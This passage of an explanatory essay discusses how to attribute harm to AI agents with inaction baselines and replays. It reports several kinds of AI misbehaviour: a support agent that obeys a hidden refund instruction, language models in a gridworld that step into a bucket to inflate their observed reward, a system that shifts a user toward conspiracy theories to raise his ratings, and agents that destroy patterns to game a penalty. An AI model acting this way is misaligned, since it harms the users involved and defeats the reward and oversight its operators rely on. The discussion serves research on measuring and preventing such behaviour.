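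The judge may also want to know what share of the failures after a drive were caused by the drive. Out of 100 mornings with a drive, 30 end in failure. At most 12 of those would have ended in failure anyway, so the drive caused at least 18, a share of at least 18/30 = 0.6. The share is exactly 0.6 if the drive never saves a camera that would have failed after a no-op, as in the first version of the simulator. In the second version, the drive saves all 12 cameras that would have failed after a no-op, so it caused all 30 failures and the share is 1.

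The 0.18 describes the policy of driving over the plate every morning, which will cause about 18 extra failures in 100 mornings if someone repairs the connector each time. The 0.6 applies only to mornings on which the camera failed after a drive. Under the assumption, it is the probability that the camera would have kept working if the robot had performed a no-op instead.

The estimated share is much less certain than it looks, although it might satisfy a judge who holds the robot responsible whenever it more probably than not made the difference. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.78, because 12 failures are too few to estimate the idle rate precisely. With 1,000 runs of each action and the same rates, the interval would shrink to about 0.51 to 0.67, which only just excludes 0.5.

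If the judge gives each drive and its matching no-op the same random seed, much of the random variation cancels out of the comparison. In the first version of the simulator, this narrows the interval for the difference to about 0.10 to 0.26 with no extra runs.

### Chaotic worlds

In some environments, even a tiny action can change much of what happens afterwards. Suppose the robot drives one tray to the left at dawn, far from the camera and the loose plate. This shifts the draughts in the greenhouse, and by noon different gusts pull on the cable at different times. If a detailed simulator replays the morning with a no-op in place of that action, the simulated morning soon differs widely from the real one, even with the same random seed.

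If the connector slipped on the real morning, it will still hold in about 88 out of 100 replays with the no-op, because slips are rare. Under the but-for test, the robot is therefore responsible for the slip. In a sense this is correct, since that slip would not have happened without that drive, but by the same reasoning anyone who opened a door that morning is responsible too. Over many runs, the connector slips just as often after the drive as after the no-op, so the robot is not responsible if we compare rates. That seems the better result, because the robot did nothing to make the camera less safe.

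Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) had to deal with this in *SafeLife 1.0*, a test of side effects built on Conway's Game of Life, which is a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three. The rules involve no chance, but patterns can develop chaotically, so any uncertainty about the starting grid leads to widely different outcomes. SafeLife also has "spawners", which create living cells at random.

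Their baseline is therefore a distribution of states without the agent. They let a copy of the starting grid run untouched until the time *t* at which the agent finished, then record the next 1,000 states. They also record the 1,000 states that follow from the grid the agent left behind. For each type of cell, they calculate how often it occupies each square in the two sets of states, then measure how much they would have to move, add or remove to turn one pattern of frequencies into the other. Two chaotic patterns of similar density count as close even if no state of one matches any state of the other.

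Chance also affects this measure. Two sets of states can differ by about 10 per cent of the average number of randomly changing cells, even if no agent touched either grid. This error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of recorded states. Anyone using such a measure should first compare two sets of states recorded under inaction, to see how large a difference chance alone produces.

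Each set of 1,000 states comes from a single run rather than 1,000 separate ones. This saves a lot of computing, but it requires the world to be roughly *ergodic*, which means that one long run visits states about as often as many separate runs would. Game of Life patterns usually meet this condition because they settle down or keep regrowing, but a camera that breaks permanently doesn't. If the connector happens to slip early in the one idle run, the camera is broken in nearly all 1,000 recorded states, and if it holds, the camera may work in all of them. Neither result is close to the true rate of 12 per cent, so the judge needs separate runs when damage to a sensor is permanent.

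Wainwright and Eckersley average their scores over 100 levels, each played ten times, so the result measures how an agent tends to behave. They use this baseline only for testing. In training, they tried a simpler penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. This backfired when the grid had spawners, because agents destroyed newly formed patterns to bring the grid closer to its starting state.

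### When a person supplies the reward

Researchers have also applied an inaction baseline to the source of reward. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider AI systems that earn reward by satisfying a person. What satisfies that person can change, and the system may cause the change. They write θₜ for the person's state of mind at step *t*, including preferences, beliefs and moods, and give each θ its own reward function R_θ.

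Their definitions compare a system with the usual inaction policy, written π_noop. The *natural reward evolution* is the probability distribution over the whole sequence of reward functions under that policy:

P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop)

where H is the number of steps. A policy π *influences the reward* if it gives this sequence a different distribution. An objective creates *incentives for reward influence* if every policy that is optimal for it influences the reward.

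In the paper's main example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them puts Bob in the "influenced" state at the next step, and doing nothing puts him in the "natural" state. Bob starts in the natural state and rates each action according to his current state.

| Bob's state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
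| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Over two steps, doing nothing earns 20 and showing conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 30 and showing them earns 100. So with three or more steps, a system that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them will turn him into a conspiracy theorist. His states are then natural, influenced, influenced, whereas doing nothing would have kept him in the natural state throughout, so by the definition the system has influenced his reward function.

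The definition sets no threshold. If Bob had a 12 per cent chance of becoming a conspiracy theorist anyway and a system made it 12.1 per cent, that system influenced the reward. The influence also need not serve any purpose. Carroll and colleagues imagine an objective that rewards a system only for acting randomly. If random actions happen to shift people's reward functions, this objective counts as creating an incentive to influence them. They chose a broad definition because accidental influence can be harmful too. But almost any system that deals with people will change something, so a judge learns little from knowing only that there was influence, and also needs a measure of its size, like the 0.18 for the connector.

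The definition can also miss changes to individuals, because it compares only distributions. Suppose half of all people like Bob would become conspiracy theorists if left alone. A system that converted exactly the other half, and talked the first half out of it, would alter everyone's reward function while leaving the distribution unchanged. Only a comparison of each person's outcomes with and without the system, holding chance events fixed, could detect this, and we can't observe the same person under both conditions.

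This definition does not distinguish good influence from bad. Carroll and colleagues give a second example, in which an AI personal trainer can nudge a tired woman, Diana, to exercise. She dislikes the nudge while tired but is glad of it once energised. The numbers are identical to those in Bob's example, so no formula that uses only those numbers can allow the trainer's nudge and rule out the conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues suggest accepting a policy only if it scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person might have. In both examples, the only policy that passes is to do nothing.

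A robot changes the camera's errors whether it wipes the lens or muddies it, but the greenhouse's designers, or anyone else, can feel the soil to find out which picture is more accurate. Bob has no comparable test that both of his selves would accept.

Choosing a no-op is no easier for a recommender than for a robot. In one of the paper's examples, a website can serve either ordinary news or clickbait, which leaves its users disillusioned. Neither action amounts to doing nothing, so Carroll and colleagues treat serving news as the no-op and admit that the choice is "somewhat arbitrary". If clickbait were the default, switching to news would count as influencing users. In an appendix, they list baselines from research on whether social media algorithms amplify certain content. The most common is a reverse chronological feed, but others include a different recommender, random recommendations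 and no platform at all. They still think the definition helps with theoretical analysis, and advise more caution about influence where the no-op is especially hard to identify.

### Replaying language-model agents

Agents built on language models leave a complete written log, which makes replaying their runs attractive. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents a tool for finding the step at which such an agent went wrong. In its main example, a customer-support agent reads a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a full refund, decides to obey, and issues the refund. The tool goes back to a chosen step, has the model choose again, and runs the rest of the task many times to measure how often it still ends badly.

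Reproducing the same random outcomes is difficult with these models. Companies that host them process many requests together, which can cause tiny rounding differences that change the output even when the settings remove deliberate randomness. A model running alone on a local computer with a fixed seed repeats itself exactly. But once the judge changes one action, the model reads different text from then on, so the old random numbers no longer correspond to the same choices. Shah leaves that problem for later work and compares distributions instead.

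Resampling one step also resamples every step after it, which can make an earlier step look responsible for a later failure. Suppose a task has three steps and fails only if step 2 goes wrong, which happens three times in ten. If step 2 went wrong in the recorded run and the judge resamples it, the failure rate drops from 1 to 0.3. Resampling step 1 also lowers the rate to 0.3, because step 2 is resampled with it, although step 1 had nothing to do with the failure. Resampling step 3 leaves the rate at 1. Shah therefore uses a *point-of-commitment rule*, which blames the latest step whose measured effect is still clearly different from zero, in this case step 2. In a synthetic test of this kind, where the middle step was decisive, the tool correctly identified that step.

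The rule identifies only one step, so it can't handle a failure that needs two mistakes. For these, the tool estimates Shapley values, which divide the effect among the steps. In a test where the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong, it gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45 and gave a third, irrelevant step about zero. The sum was 0.909, and the exact value was 0.91.

The main limitation for judging tampering is that resampling compares what the agent did with what the same agent would probably do on another try. An agent that tampers every time is therefore cleared, as it is under the usual-behaviour default. A judge can also use the tool to force a particular action, so it could run a no-op comparison for any agent that has one.

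*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) adds a control that Shah's resampling lacks. The benchmark tests whether one model can repair another's failed task by changing a single action. The tasks take place in a simulated back office with refunds, e-mails and stock records. The software restores the exact state before the chosen step and checks that every earlier observation comes out the same. It then carries out the replacement action and lets the original agent finish the task, repeating this five times. As a *placebo*, it does the same with the agent's original action. The score is the success rate after the replacement minus the success rate after the placebo.

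The placebo matters because a failed run is partly bad luck, and a fresh attempt often goes better. When the experimenters replayed the original action at a randomly chosen step, the agent went on to succeed 27.7 per cent of the time. Without a placebo, a useless diagnosis would get credit for those recoveries. Across 62 failed runs, the highest-scoring of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo, with a 95 per cent interval of 40 to 63. In one run, seven models rewrote a faulty e-mail, and the agent succeeded all five times, but only once with the placebo. Another model corrected a refund one step earlier. The agent then failed all five times, although it had succeeded three times with the placebo, so the correction scored −60.

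A placebo also corrects for re-rolling. In the three-step task, the judge's change to step 1 re-rolls step 2 in both sets of runs, so both fail three times in ten and the difference is zero. The 100 replays of the drive over the floor plate serve the same purpose. A judge who skipped them and compared the one recorded failure with the 12 per cent idle rate would estimate the drive's effect at 0.88 instead of 0.18.

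Five runs per action are too few to judge a single occasion, since each run shifts the rate by 20 points. Canale and Soulis rely on averaging over many tasks. Their benchmark also shows why doing nothing is a poor baseline for failed tasks. An agent that did nothing failed all 720 generated tasks they checked, so no agent could be blamed, compared with inaction, for leaving a task undone. Inaction works better as a baseline for damage, such as a refund to the wrong customer, because an idle agent would not have issued the refund.

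### A gap without a control run

Many experiments on reward hacking report two scores and include no replay. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the AI Safety Gridworlds into text and had four language models play them. In one of these gridworlds, the tomato-watering world, an agent that steps into the bucket sees every plant as watered. The prompt included the grid, the symbol representing the model and the four moves, but didn't explain the goal. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps.

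| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 | 9.85 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 | 7.08 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 | 4.00 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 | 0 |

The hidden reward counts the plants that really are watered, so it corresponds to the intended reward. A gap between the observed and hidden reward shows that the observed reward was wrong, which is reward corruption. Luck can't explain the gap for GPT-5-mini, because across five random seeds its average observed reward stayed between 13.11 and 13.44 and its hidden reward between 3.11 and 3.61.

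But a gap can also open without the agent's help, as it did on the foggy night. To find the agent's part, the experimenters would need the same two scores from runs in which the agent takes only the no-op:

gap caused by the agent = (observed − hidden) with the agent acting − (observed − hidden) with the agent idle

For instance, if idle runs had shown a gap of 4 points, GPT-5-mini would have caused 5.85 points of its 9.85-point gap. Çağatan and Zhao report no idle-run control, and this gridworld lacks a no-op action.

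In this gridworld, the rules mostly make up for the missing idle control. Only the bucket falsifies the view, and the agent has to walk into it. An agent that idled from the start would presumably show no gap, so the whole 9.85 would be due to the agent's actions. The control would still be useful for the hidden reward, because it would show whether 3.41 is any better than leaving the tomatoes alone. In a world with fog, worn connectors or other agents, the experimenters couldn't work out the idle gap from the rules and would have to measure it.

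Even a full no-op control would not show that a model went to the bucket for the reward. Çağatan and Zhao say only that the large gaps are "consistent with exploiting the observation channel". In another of their gridworlds, a model got a high safety score for walking into a tile that could shut it down, but its written reasoning misidentified the tile as something to collect. A model could likewise enter the bucket without having identified what it does. Runs with random moves would show how often that happens by accident.
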